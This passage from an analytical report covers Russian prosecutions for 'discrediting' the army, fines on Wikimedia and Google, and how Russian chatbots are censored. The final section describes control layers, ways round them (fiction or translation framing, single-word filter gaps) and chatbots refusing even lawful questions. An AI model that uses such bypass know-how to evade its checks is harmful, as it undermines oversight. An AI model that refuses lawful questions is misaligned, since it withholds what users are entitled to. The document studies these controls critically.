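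The doctrine also changes when the limitation period, the time the state has to act, begins. For discrediting, this period was three months in 2022. The change makes no difference in the April example, because three months from 24 February had not yet passed. But if the officer instead found the post in April 2024, a period counted from publication would have ended in May 2022. For a continuing offence, the administrative code counts from the day officials discover the offence, so the state could still act against the author.

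Enforcement has reached posts made years before the 2022 laws. In 2017 Rustem Kyamilev, a Crimean Tatar lawyer, reposted a press conference at which the politician Grigory Yavlinsky called on Russia to leave the war in Syria. After 2022 a court fined him 50,000 roubles for discrediting the army with that repost. The Supreme Court of Crimea upheld the fine and ignored his lawyers' argument that the law could not apply retroactively, according to Dosh's *Crimean Tatar human rights activist fined for discrediting the army*.

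OVD-Info warns that police may have taken a screenshot of a post before its author deleted it, in which case the defendant can cite the deletion only as a mitigating circumstance. Under the continuing-violation doctrine, an old post that is still online after its author has paid a fine for a different one could also count as the repeat offence. It is unclear whether prosecutors have tried this.

Investigators could bring charges over some old posts without the doctrine. In 2025 they charged Pavel Sutkin, a historian of Russian cooking, under Article 207.3 for a repost about Bucha dated 3 April 2022, and a court jailed him in October to await trial. The repost came a month after the law took effect, and the limitation period for the aggravated crime is ten years.

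### The Selkova ruling

Russia's Constitutional Court endorsed the doctrine in Ruling 575-O of 28 March 2024, in a case about banned symbols. Elena Selkova, a municipal deputy in Moscow, published posts in 2019 containing the logo of Alexei Navalny's campaign offices. A court declared the offices extremist in 2021, and in 2022 Selkova was fined under Article 20.3 of the administrative code for displaying their symbols. She argued that this punished her for something that had been legal when she did it. The judges replied that the offence is the public display, so the display has to stop once an organisation is banned, regardless of when the material was posted.

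The ruling applies to discrediting only by analogy. The Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group draws that analogy in *Liability for old published materials in the Internet*, which points to Article 20.3.3 as a similar provision and cites a June 2024 decision in which an appeal court upheld liability for comments about the army. The firm's summary of the decision does not indicate that the comments were posted before the offence existed, so the example adds little support for the analogy.

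The two articles also treat intent differently. A logo on a web page is on display today, whatever its owner intended in 2019, but Article 20.3.3 depends on the person's aim as well. Shlosberg can hardly have aimed in January 2022 to discredit an operation that began the next month, and a person who has forgotten an old post has no aim in leaving it up. To apply the Selkova reasoning to discrediting, a court has to treat a failure to delete as a purposeful act. Lower courts had been doing so for two years before the ruling, as Dorokhov's fine shows, so the ruling supported an existing practice.

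### The European Court's objection

Eleven months after Selkova lost, the European Court rejected this approach in paragraph 122 of *Novaya Gazeta*. It named Dorokhov and Shlosberg among the applicants whose posts predated the law but stayed accessible afterwards. The judges said the posts had broken no law when they were made, so the applicants could not have known they were committing an offence, "whether with intent or negligence". They called it an "unreasonable and disproportionate burden" to expect people to predict future bans or keep checking their accounts for words that had since become illegal, and said this would discourage free expression.

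The Court's objection is convincing for people in Dorokhov's position, but it doesn't settle the hardest case, in which a state tells an author to remove material that was lawful when published and punishes only a refusal. A state can have good reasons to want such material taken down, for example when a court finds that a photograph invades someone's privacy. The author would then know about the rule and have a chance to comply, which would answer most of the Court's objection. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the Russian authorities gave Dorokhov such a chance.

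Some Russian judges did enforce the limitation period. In September 2022 a court fined Nazhmudin Abdurakhmanov, from Khasavyurt in Dagestan, 40,000 roubles for pacifist posts on the social network Odnoklassniki. Dagestan's Supreme Court cancelled the fine because the three-month limitation period had expired before proceedings began, according to Caucasian Knot's *Dagestan SC cancels fine imposed on local resident for discrediting army* (2023). This ruling is hard to reconcile with the continuing-violation doctrine, unless he had deleted the posts or the police had known about them for months. The report does not establish whether either was true.

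Avtozak LIVE found 80 first-year cases that judges dropped because the time limit had expired, fewer than 2% of the rulings it examined. Police delay may explain many of them, so they do not show that judges were rejecting the continuing-violation doctrine. Still, two people with equally old posts could get opposite results.

### How many cases there have been

By 1 December 2025 Russian courts had heard 12,019 administrative cases of discrediting the army, along with the 227 criminal ones, or about one criminal case for every 53 administrative cases. NeMoskva counted 337 criminal cases under Article 207.3 by 1 January 2026. Courts passed a sentence in 293 of them, and in 22 they ordered compulsory medical treatment, which usually means a psychiatric hospital.

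The annual figures come from several sources that count different things.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative discrediting cases opened (OVD-Info) | 5,511 | 2,949 | 2,119 | No full-year figure |
| Convictions for criminal discrediting, Article 280.3 (official) | 3 | 50 | 68 | 39 in January–June |
| Convictions under Article 207.3 (official) | 14 | 65 | 90 | 46 in January–June |
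| People newly prosecuted under these two articles or Article 280.4, on calls to act against state security (Memorial) | Not given | 244 | 168 | 85 known; 109 forecast |

The administrative case counts are fairly reliable because independent projects found similar numbers. The news site Mediazona counted 5,614 cases by the end of 2022 and 8,590 by the end of 2023, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN. Both figures are within about 2% of OVD-Info's totals.

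Convictions rose while new prosecutions fell, mainly because a criminal case takes months, and sometimes more than a year, to reach a verdict. Discrediting convictions were also low in 2022 partly because prosecutors could bring a criminal case only after a person had already been fined once. The fall in new prosecutions looks steeper in OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026), which records a drop from 79 to 45 under Article 207.3 and from 57 to 17 for criminal discrediting. But many cases become public late, and Memorial's forecast, which adjusts for this delay, still implies a fall of about a third across the three articles.

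Outcomes for defendants are less certain because courts publish only some of their judgments. NeMoskva found texts for 101 of the 227 criminal discrediting cases. Courts imposed fines in 44 of them, mostly of 100,000 to 250,000 roubles, prison terms in 23 and suspended sentences in 19. They released defendants in six because the limitation period had expired, and the rest had no recorded outcome or went back to prosecutors or to other courts. Not all the known sentences were for speech. The longest terms, up to five and a half years, went to men who had attacked a former Wagner fighter outside a café, which the court classed as discrediting the army.

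NeMoskva found the texts of 120 verdicts under Article 207.3, 70 of which imposed prison terms. Courts passed 49 verdicts in the defendant's absence, and these included the harshest sentences, of seven years or more. The lawyer and blogger Mark Feigin, who lives in France, received eleven years. The average sentence in this sample would therefore exaggerate the time people spend in prison. Even so, defendants sentenced in absentia cannot safely return home.

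In April 2026 the Supreme Court's Judicial Department removed two decades of court statistics from its website and labelled them "temporarily unavailable", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access* (2026). The data for the second half of 2025, due that month, did not appear. The official series on military "fakes" and discrediting therefore stops in June 2025, and later counts depend on what journalists and activists can collect from individual court websites.

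### Did people stop speaking?

Cases may have fallen because the penalties frightened people into silence, but also because the police moved on to other charges, and there is good evidence that they did. Officially recorded convictions for justifying or promoting terrorism rose from 318 in 2022 to 453 in 2024, with another 281 in the first half of 2025. By OVD-Info's count, investigators used this charge more than any other against statements about the war in 2025. Some of those statements praised attacks or armed groups, so not all of them would have been "fakes" or discrediting cases in 2022.

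The two main monitors disagree about the overall trend. OVD-Info found that politically motivated criminal cases fell to pre-war levels in 2025, while Memorial expects that year's total to be a record. The difference seems to come largely from terrorism and treason cases, many of which Memorial includes but OVD-Info does not treat as political by default. Russia.Post's *OVD-Info Releases Annual Report on Persecution in Russia* (2026) suggests that the apparent decline may reflect a move into these "gray areas".

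Case numbers also depend on how active the police are in each region. Annexed Crimea had 1,509 administrative discrediting cases, more than Moscow's 1,244, although Moscow has roughly seven times as many people. Crimeans may well be more hostile to the war, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Two published figures for the share of cases that concerned online speech can't be compared to measure self-censorship. Avtozak LIVE classed 41% of first-year cases as online, and the news outlet Verstka put the figure at 75% for 2022 to 2024, according to The New Times' *«Verstka»: Over three years of war, more than 9,500 administrative cases* (2025). The two projects must have defined "online" differently, because the first year produced so many of the cases that the overall share could not have reached 75% even if every later case had been online. The apparent rise is therefore not reliable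 evidence of a retreat from the streets. Better evidence of self-censorship is that most of the prosecutions for online posts that OVD-Info recorded in 2025 concerned posts from earlier years. People may have been writing fewer new posts, but investigators working through old accounts would produce the same pattern.

Nobody can calculate from these sources how much speech the laws prevented, because none of them includes a count of the statements people decided not to make. The European Court wrote that such penalties inevitably foster self-censorship, which is a reasonable inference from their severity, but the Court did not measure the effect.

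The most direct evidence is what people deleted, as Novaya Gazeta did with its war coverage on the day the laws passed. After the Selkova ruling, Pepeliaev Group advised companies to search their websites and their officers' publications and delete any mentions of extremist or terrorist organisations. That advice was about banned organisations, not the war, but the continuing-violation doctrine gives anyone who criticised the invasion the same reason to delete old posts. The risk to any one person is small, with about 12,000 administrative cases in nearly four years in a country of more than 140 million. But deleting a post takes little effort, and someone like Bezrukikh could not have known that his comment would be among the few that police picked out.

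## What happened when Russia fined platforms for statements written by others?

Prosecutors can charge people who criticise the war, but those people often post on websites that someone else owns. When the invasion began, Article 13.41 of Russia's administrative code already penalised companies for leaving up material that the state had told them to remove, whoever wrote it. President Putin signed the article into law in December 2020, and it applies to foreign companies too (Richter, 2021, *Fines for Internet companies significantly increased*).

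### From a takedown demand to a share of revenue

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia*, a July 2025 judgment on fines against the owner of YouTube, sets out the procedure:

1. The Prosecutor General's Office identifies material it considers unlawful and instructs Roskomnadzor to restrict access to it.
2. Roskomnadzor works out which company hosts the page and sends that company a takedown demand.
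3. The owner of the site has 24 hours to remove the material.
4. If the material stays up, a court can fine the company 800,000 to 4 million roubles. The range is 3 to 8 million for calls to extremism, information about drugs or sexual images of children.
5. For a repeat offence, the court can take a share of the company's annual revenue, from 5% to 20%, and at least 4 million roubles.

A prosecutor does not have to show that the company knew a statement was false, although Article 207.3 requires this for individuals. The prosecutor only has to show that the company received a demand to remove the item and left it up. Companies were better off in one respect than people fined for old posts under the continuing-violation doctrine, because they received a demand first and had a day to decide whether to comply.

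A day is a short time to check a report about an air strike. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned in a 2018 recommendation, which the European Court quotes, that very short deadlines encourage companies to take down legal content.

The grounds for a demand also widened during the war. In spring 2022 Roskomnadzor accused YouTube channels and videos of extremism or of spreading false information of public importance. On paper, the false-information ground applied only if the information created a risk of harm, such as mass disorder. A law of 14 July 2022 added a separate ground without that condition, covering false information about the army and material discrediting it.

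### Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia, was an early target. In April 2022 a Moscow court fined it a total of 5 million roubles (about 57,000 euros) for leaving up Russian-language articles about the war, including one on the killings in Bucha. Fines of 2 million roubles followed in November 2022 and February 2023.

The foundation appealed against the first fines. It argued that Russia has no jurisdiction over an organisation that publishes worldwide in some 300 languages, and that the articles were accurate because volunteers had taken them from published sources that any reader could check. The first argument is weaker, because many governments apply their laws to foreign websites that their residents read. The second would have been a good defence if the court had weighed evidence, but it took the Defence Ministry's account as the truth.

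Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a prosecutor who thought an article was wrong could have corrected it, but the correction would have lasted only if other volunteers accepted its sources. They might well have added that the ministry denied the killings in Bucha, but would be very unlikely to have removed the account of the killings because of that denial.

The Wikimedia Foundation says it does not decide what goes in the articles. Volunteers write them and set the editorial policies, while the foundation provides technical infrastructure and legal support, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026). To comply with a takedown demand, the foundation would therefore have had to overrule the volunteers who wrote the text. Article 13.41 makes no exception for this, because it penalises whoever is able to remove the item.

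The fines have grown since. On 10 November 2026 a Moscow district court imposed fines of 15.2 million roubles on four charges, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. On 30 November the same court added 10.8 million on two more, according to the Moscow city news agency's *Court fines Wikimedia 10.8 million roubles for not removing banned materials* (2026). The November fines come to more than five times the April 2022 total. Not all of them concerned the war. Vek's *Moscow court fines Wikimedia Foundation 10.8 million roubles* (2026) explains that the 30 November cases were about LGBT "propaganda", drugs and methods of suicide.

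More than four years after its first fines, the court was still penalising Wikimedia under the paragraphs for a first offence, not the repeat-offence paragraphs, which base fines on revenue. One likely reason is that the foundation sells nothing in Russia. In Google's case the judge counted revenue earned there. On that basis, even a fifth of Wikimedia's revenue would be so little that the statutory minimum of 4 million roubles would apply, and the court could impose that much or more under the first-offence paragraphs.

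On 19 November, between the two hearings that month, the Prosecutor General's Office also warned that it might declare the foundation an "undesirable" organisation, a status Russia has given to hundreds of foreign groups, universities and newsrooms. The office accused Wikimedia of a campaign to "destabilise the situation" in Russia and said the designation could follow if "destructive anti-Russian activity" continued, according to Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026). Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026) reports that the office did not specify what it considered destabilising and that the foundation had repeatedly refused to remove articles about the war.

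If prosecutors carry out the threat, the authorities would block Wikipedia in Russia. Reading it would remain legal, but donating to the foundation could bring up to five years in prison, and organising its activities up to six. Sharing a link could also lead to prosecution, and volunteers could be liable for taking part in the foundation's work, Novaya Gazeta Europe reports, drawing on guidance from OVD-Info. The foundation is based in San Francisco and can ignore a fine, but many of the volunteers live where Russian police can detain them.

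As of early December 2026 the designation was still only a warning. Kolomychenko (2026) argues in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”* that the Kremlin is running out of options because it has neither made Wikipedia comply nor developed a viable domestic alternative. The most heavily promoted rival, Ruwiki, is a censored copy of Russian Wikipedia that started in 2023. Its weakness may help explain why the authorities kept fining Wikipedia for so long instead of blocking it.

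### Google

Google had more to lose in Russia because its subsidiary there, Google Russia, sold marketing and advertising services and kept billions of roubles in a local bank. The American company, Google LLC, runs YouTube. The European Court's judgment describes four rounds of takedown demands.

| Demands | Material | What Google did | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | Various YouTube videos and channels | Complied with requests it considered legitimate; kept political speech | Several fines of 3 to 8 million roubles |
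| September 2021 | Eight videos and channels, including a video that supported the opposition and criticised Covid-19 policy | Blocked five for users in Russia; kept two videos and one channel | 7.22 billion roubles, December 2021 |
| March 2022 | The channel of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader, and other videos | Kept them | 11 million roubles in all, April 2022 |
| May 2022 | Videos reporting on the war | Kept them | 21.08 billion roubles, July 2022 |

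The fine of December 2021 was 5% of what the judge called the combined Russian revenue of Google LLC "and its affiliates" in 2020. Of that revenue, about 144 billion roubles, Google Ireland had earned 95 billion and Google Commerce Limited 49 billion, but neither company was on trial. Google LLC, the only defendant, had earned 40 million. If the judge had counted only the defendant's revenue, even the maximum rate of 20% would have produced a fine of 8 million roubles. Counting the affiliates made the fine about 900 times larger.

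In July 2022 the same judge added up the 2021 revenue of five Google companies and set the fine at 10% of the total, double the previous rate, on the grounds that the earlier fine "did not have the desired effect". The new fine came to 21,077,392,312 roubles, about 360 million euros. It nearly tripled because the revenue the judge counted had also grown by almost half in a year.

The judge justified counting the other companies' revenue by citing YouTube's terms of service and Google's privacy wording, in which "we" and "Google" cover the whole group. Google replied that a definition in a user agreement cannot make one company liable for another's offence. That objection is sound, but the judge's approach did address a real problem. Google LLC's revenue of 40 million roubles plainly understates what the group earned in Russia, and if a law counts only the revenue of a website's formal operator,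 companies could avoid larger fines by booking revenue elsewhere. A legislature could address this by specifying in the law that fines are based on group revenue. Russian law did not clearly do so, and the Russian courts never answered Google's objection. The European Court treated that failure to answer as a violation of the right to a fair trial.

The fines also escalated less automatically than the law suggests. In April 2022, four months after the first revenue-based fine, the judge gave Google ordinary fines of 11 million roubles for refusing the March demands. Three months later, a similar refusal brought a fine about 1,900 times as large. A company could not have predicted from Article 13.41 which kind of fine it would receive.

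### The penalties for suspending Tsargrad

Google also faced far larger penalties in Russia for refusing to carry someone's speech. These came from a civil lawsuit, not Article 13.41, although news reports about Google's Russian debts often mixed the two.

Tsargrad is a Russian media group whose owner is under Western sanctions for supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine. Google suspended Tsargrad's YouTube and Gmail accounts in July 2020 because of the American sanctions. In April 2021 a Moscow commercial court ordered Google to restore them or pay 100,000 roubles a day, with the daily sum doubling every week without limit. The daily payment would reach 51 million roubles in the tenth week, and the total would pass a billion in the eleventh. An appeal court later capped the total at 1 billion for the first nine months.

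McGonagle (2025), in *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia*, writes that Google refused to comply. But according to the judgment, Google restored access the day after it learned of the appeal ruling, though it did not restore Tsargrad's ability to earn advertising money. A bailiff's expert took one day to conclude that this was not enough. In March 2022 the bailiff seized about 4.6 billion roubles from Google Russia and paid Tsargrad 1 billion of it. By Google's figures, Tsargrad had been earning 24,400 roubles a day from advertising before the suspension, so the payment equalled about 112 years of that income. Tsargrad said it would use the money to support the invasion.

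Other broadcasters, most of them owned by or close to the state, then brought more than twenty similar claims, and courts granted all but two. Google calculated that the penalties had passed 16 trillion dollars by September 2022.

In May 2022 the bailiff declared Google LLC's 7.22 billion rouble takedown fine paid in full. Google Russia complained that he had paid another company's fine with money seized from its bank account for Tsargrad's lawsuit. A Moscow court rejected the complaint on the ground that Google Russia was a "de facto representative office" of Google LLC. But the court that heard Google LLC's appeals against the later fines held that Russia had jurisdiction because Google LLC had no representative office there.

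Google Russia filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, a month before the 21 billion rouble fine, so its bankruptcy is poor evidence of how takedown fines affect a company. The first fine had taken a lot of its money, but the Tsargrad order and the claims modelled on it could have used up any company's money.

### The European Court on pressure to censor

In July 2025 the European Court held unanimously that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression twice, through the takedown fines and the penalties over Tsargrad. As in the *Novaya Gazeta* case, Russia did not take part in the proceedings.

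The judges found that the size of the takedown fines, combined with the threat of more, "exerted considerable pressure" on Google to censor YouTube. The fines were likely to make the company less willing to host criticism of the authorities, and they forced platforms to censor on the state's behalf. The judges also found that the Russian courts had not examined whether the videos were untrue, how many people had seen them or what harm they had done, although the law at the time banned information only if it was false and posed a risk.

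Google kept the war reporting that Roskomnadzor wanted removed, so the judgment does not record the fines succeeding. This hardly matters legally, because under the Court's case law a threat of penalties for failing to restrict content already interferes with free expression. But it matters to anyone using the case as evidence of how fines change what people can read, because the judges inferred the chilling effect from the size of the penalties rather than from a list of videos that Google had removed out of fear.

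The ruling does not condemn every large fine on a platform. The judges relied on the political nature of the videos and the Russian courts' poor reasoning as well as the size of the fines, and they noted that none of the material contained hate speech or incited violence. They also said platforms have duties of care when they manage or promote what users post, including through algorithms. Judge Darian Pavli, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that states may require large platforms to guard against the mass spread of harmful content but may not force them to police speech that the Convention clearly protects. Pavli also complained that the majority had not explained what a platform is, if it is not a traditional publisher. That question is even harder to answer for an AI company, because its own software writes the text.

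### How much leverage the fines gave

In the two cases, Russia's ability to collect a fine depended on whether the platform's owner had assets in the country. A bailiff could empty Google Russia's account within weeks, but Wikimedia had no Russian subsidiary to seize from.

It is much less clear whether assets also made Google more obedient. Google blocked five of the eight items in September 2021, when it still had its Russian business, whereas Wikimedia refused to remove its war articles. But when Google blocked those items, the court had imposed only ordinary fines on it, which were trivial for a company of its size. Richter recorded that even before Article 13.41 existed, Roskomnadzor was complaining that Google left up to 30% of illegal content in its search results, which implies that Google was already removing at least 70%. Much of what it removed may have been material it would have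 blocked in many countries, such as child abuse images or drug sales.

Google was barely tested on whether it would remove war reporting while it faced fines in the billions and still had a full bank account in Moscow. The first revenue-based fine came in late December 2021, and the bailiff seized the account on 22 March 2022. By the time Google refused the May demands, the money was gone, and a company that has lost its local assets has less reason to fear the next fine. So the Russian state used up much of its leverage over Google in the first months of the war. Companies that stayed may have been more obedient, but we can't tell that from either of these cases.

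Google could also comply in part by blocking a video for users in Russia while leaving it up everywhere else. The company gives up less with a local block than it would by deleting the video. This makes quiet compliance easier, especially since viewers abroad see no change and have no reason to protest.

### A fixed item

Every demand in these cases concerned an article, video or channel that already existed at a known address. Roskomnadzor could find it and identify its host. Google's staff could watch a video and decide whether they considered it political speech, as they did with the eight items of September 2021. After 24 hours, an official could open the same page to check whether the material was still there. Neither the company nor the court had to predict what anyone might say next, and the company did not have to search the rest of its site.

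Volunteers can rewrite a disputed sentence in a Wikipedia article after a demand arrives, but the page and its past versions remain available for inspection. The demands to block whole channels went further, since blocking Navalny's channel also kept out videos that his team had yet to make. Google could still block that channel for Russian viewers without affecting the rest of YouTube. A language model's answer, however, does not exist until a user asks for it, so Roskomnadzor would have no page to name in its demand.

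## How do chatbots in Russia answer questions about the war, and how are their answers controlled?

Russian chatbots often either decline to answer questions about the war or give the official account. The best known is Alice, a voice assistant and chatbot from Yandex, the company often called Russia's Google. Alice has an estimated 66 million monthly users in Russia, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*. In May 2024, senior officials criticized Yandex because Alice would not discuss the war, and a Yandex manager publicly explained why it wouldn't.

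### The dispute over Alice

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, was the first to complain about Yandex's chatbot. He asked it when the United States passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, and where to find a monument to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. It replied that it was still learning and did not want to look stupid. It gave the distance from Kyiv to the Russian border city of Belgorod as 429 km, but avoided the question when he repeated it. Medvedev wrote that this gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as "foreign agents", a status that brings many legal restrictions, according to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*. A group of Russian investors had taken over the company days earlier.

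Later that month Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained at a forum in St Petersburg that neither Alice nor Marusya, a rival assistant from the social network VKontakte, would answer the questions "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?". He said that he had expected propaganda from the American chatbot ChatGPT, but that it had given both sides' opinions.

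Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, said that on some topics the company could face criminal prosecution. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) quotes him as saying that "avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now", because a wrong answer would most likely get the service banned.

Igor Ashmanov, another council member, wanted something different from Fadeyev. He saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*.

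The two-sided answer that Fadeyev praised would have been risky for Yandex, because half of it would be the statement about Bucha for which Russian courts have sent people to prison. Attributing that half to "one side" offers little protection, since investigators charged a seventeen-year-old who had reposted a Ukrainian official's claim and added that he hoped it was a lie. Ashmanov's single answer is legally safe only if the model gives it every time. Refusing to answer was the easiest of the three options for an engineer to implement in 2024.

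Kraynov did not name an article of the Criminal Code in the remarks that these outlets carried. *Censored AI*, an article by the Lithuanian campaign group Res Publica, links his words to the "fakes" provisions, which is plausible but is the group's own interpretation. Article 207.3 punishes individuals, and the ban he feared is not one of its penalties. The ban would more likely have come from Roskomnadzor, which can block a service without convicting anyone.

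### Complaints to prosecutors

Politicians have also asked prosecutors to investigate AI systems, mostly over images. In April 2023 Sergei Mironov, leader of the party A Just Russia, filed a complaint about Kandinsky, an image generator from the state-owned bank Sber. Reuters' *Zombie alert* (2023) reported his objection that Kandinsky consistently produced negative images of Russia. It had drawn a zombie-like creature for the prompt "I am a Z-patriot" (supporters of the invasion display the letter Z) and the colours of the Ukrainian flag for "Donbas is Russia".

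Leonid Slutsky, who leads the nationalist party LDPR, went further in 2025. His party's youth wing had asked Shedevrum, Yandex's image generator, for a Russian cosmonaut and got one with an American flag. Slutsky said he would ask the Prosecutor General's Office to check the developer for signs of the crime of discrediting the armed forces, according to www1.ru's *The "Shedevrum" neural network under scrutiny*. The offence doesn't seem to fit, because a cosmonaut's flag has nothing to do with the use of the army, and criminal discrediting normally requires an earlier fine. But Slutsky's choice of offence suggests that "discrediting" had become a general threat against technology companies whose products displeased politicians.

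None of these accounts reports that prosecutors charged Yandex or Sber over anything their systems generated. A trial of either company's managers would probably have made headlines, but an official could have warned them informally without any press coverage. The absence of known charges is therefore weak evidence that officials left the companies alone.

### Where a provider can intervene

To stop its chatbot Alice from telling users that Russian soldiers killed civilians in Bucha, Yandex could change the text the model learns from, train the finished model further, give it instructions, restrict the sources it consults, or check its answers before users see them. *Punished for a Prompt*, an article on Russia's AI bill by the science outlet T-invariant, describes changing the training text, further training, and checking answers, and finds that providers usually combine these methods.

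**Training data.** The company can remove every report of the killings in Bucha from the text before training begins. T-invariant calls this the most effective method, because a model cannot reproduce a report it has never processed. It is also the slowest, because any later change requires retraining the model. T-invariant gives the example of *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel targeted in the state's campaign against LGBT themes. Retraining a model to erase all trace of the book would be prohibitively expensive, and far more people have written about Bucha than about the novel.

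The method's failures could embarrass the state too, because a model with a gap in its training data may fill it with an invention. If asked about Bucha, for example, it could describe a battle that never took place. The company also may not control the training data. Res Publica reports that German Gref, the head of Sber, said in July 2026 that Yandex had built its latest model by adapting Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex denies it. But any developer that does start from someone else's model inherits whatever the original developer left in the data.

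Fine-tuning adjusts a chatbot's answers after its main training. People rate sample answers as good or bad, and further training makes answers like the good ones more likely. Yandex's raters could mark down any answer that blames Russian troops for Bucha and reward a refusal or the Defence Ministry's version. Each change requires new examples and another round of fine-tuning. This is much quicker than repeating the main training, but still too slow for a list of banned names that grows every week.

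Fine-tuning makes an answer less likely but does not delete what the model learned earlier, so a user who asks indirectly may still get that answer. The training can also generalise in unintended ways. T-invariant points out that a Ukrainian fighter and a Russian serviceman can both fit the description of a patriot defending the homeland, so a model trained to praise the Russian may also praise the Ukrainian.

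A chatbot's provider can give the model standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which might tell it to decline questions about civilian deaths. An engineer can rewrite them in minutes, and the change applies to the next conversation. But both the instructions and the user's messages are text that influences the model's answer, so the model may not follow the instructions in a long conversation or when a user frames the question as fiction or translation. Outsiders can rarely read these instructions, so it is difficult to know how much Russian providers rely on them.

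Many chatbots search the web or a chosen set of sites, and the program passes the pages it finds to the model along with the user's question. A provider can quickly limit the search to approved sites by editing a list. When Thomas Kent, a professor at Columbia University, asked Alice about Russian elections, the answer cited three Russian websites on citizens' guaranteed right to vote. It left out the government's influence over who may stand, and an omission like this can mislead readers even if every sentence in the answer is true.

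However, approved sources do not control what the model has already learned. In August 2025 a pro-war blogger asked GigaChat, Sber's chatbot, for "objective, independent" media in Russian. Its list included several outlets that the state has labelled "foreign agents" or banned. GigaChat praised one of them, Meduza, for its "commitment to providing facts without bias". It also suggested bloggers to follow, including Lev Shlosberg, the politician who received an eleven-year sentence a year later. Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025) reports that journalists at The Bell obtained a similar answer, which recommended banned newsrooms while linking to Ruwiki, the censored, state-approved copy of Wikipedia.

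One day after The Bell published its findings, GigaChat was recommending the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead. Sber could hardly have retrained a large model in a day, so it almost certainly changed the chatbot's instructions, its sources or a filter.

**Output filters** can compare a chatbot's answer with a list of banned words or names, or use a second model to classify it. Some also check the user's question, so that the model doesn't generate an answer that would be blocked. Engineers can update a filter without changing the model. T-invariant calls filters a crude solution that protects developers from liability, and says most Russian models have them.

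Such controls can be changed quickly. Users had been asking Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, for pictures of a naked Vladimir Putin for fun. On 26 April 2023, the day Mironov complained about Kandinsky, the request began to return a Russian flag, and about twenty minutes later it returned a flowery meadow, according to The Insider. Mironov's complaint was about the colours of the flag, which Kandinsky continued to get wrong. A filter can block a picture but can't make the model draw more accurately. This filter also depended on a single word, so the prompt "Putin in yellow underwear" still worked.

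Filters may also catch a forbidden statement only after the user has started reading, because chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model generates it, and a filter may need several sentences to recognise the statement. The provider can delay every answer until the check is complete, which makes the service feel slow, or show the text at once and delete it if the filter flags it.

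### What a filter lets through

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes at the scale of a national chatbot. A hypothetical service might receive 1,000,000 questions about the war each day and, without a filter, give 20,000 answers containing a statement that the law forbids. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 3% of the others would miss 1,000 forbidden answers and block 29,400 permitted ones each day.

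| | Forbidden answers | Lawful answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 19,000 | 29,400 | 48,400 |
| Shown to the user | 1,000 | 950,600 | 951,600 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 1,000 of the 20,000 forbidden answers (5%) and wrongly blocks 29,400 of the 980,000 lawful ones (3%). About 61% of the answers it blocks are lawful, because lawful answers outnumber forbidden ones by 49 to one.

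If controls missed a thousand chatbot answers a day, the total in under two weeks would exceed the roughly 12,000 administrative discrediting cases that Russian courts heard in almost four years. Whether each answer would count as an offence is a separate legal question, but no provider could promise officials that its model would never produce such an answer.

The company can make the filter stricter. If the stricter version catches 99% of forbidden answers and wrongly blocks 10% of lawful ones, only 200 forbidden answers get through, but 98,000 lawful ones are blocked. For each additional forbidden answer it stops, the filter blocks about 86 more lawful ones. A company that expects a small fine for each mistake might decide against the stricter filter. One that expects a total ban, as Kraynov did, would readily adopt it and might prefer to decline the whole subject, in which case users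 would also lose answers that no law prohibits, such as the distance from Kyiv to Belgorod.

### Alice in three languages

The most widely reported audit of Russian AI on the war comes from Policy Genome, a project that Ihor Samokhodskyi founded in Ukraine. He asked six chatbots seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, for a total of 126 answers. The questions covered well-documented subjects on which Russia has spread false accounts, such as who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and whether it housed secret bioweapons laboratories.

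Alice's answers depended heavily on the language. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that in Russian it endorsed Kremlin narratives on six of the seven questions (86%) and refused none. In English it refused six of the seven. In Ukrainian it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews report, *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

Samokhodskyi also recorded his screen while asking in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice gave a correct answer, but a refusal replaced it seconds later. Samokhodskyi's opinion article *I tested Russia's AI* calls this the "smoking gun" and concludes that "the system knows the truth" and is programmed to hide it.

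The recording is good evidence of an output filter, since a model that had learned to refuse would not normally write the full answer first. It also shows that Yandex had not removed the facts about Bucha from all the English material its model could draw on. It does not show who wanted the filter or which law they had in mind. Samokhodskyi is more careful when describing his method in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* than he is in his article. He writes that the aim is "not to prove intent or infer causality".

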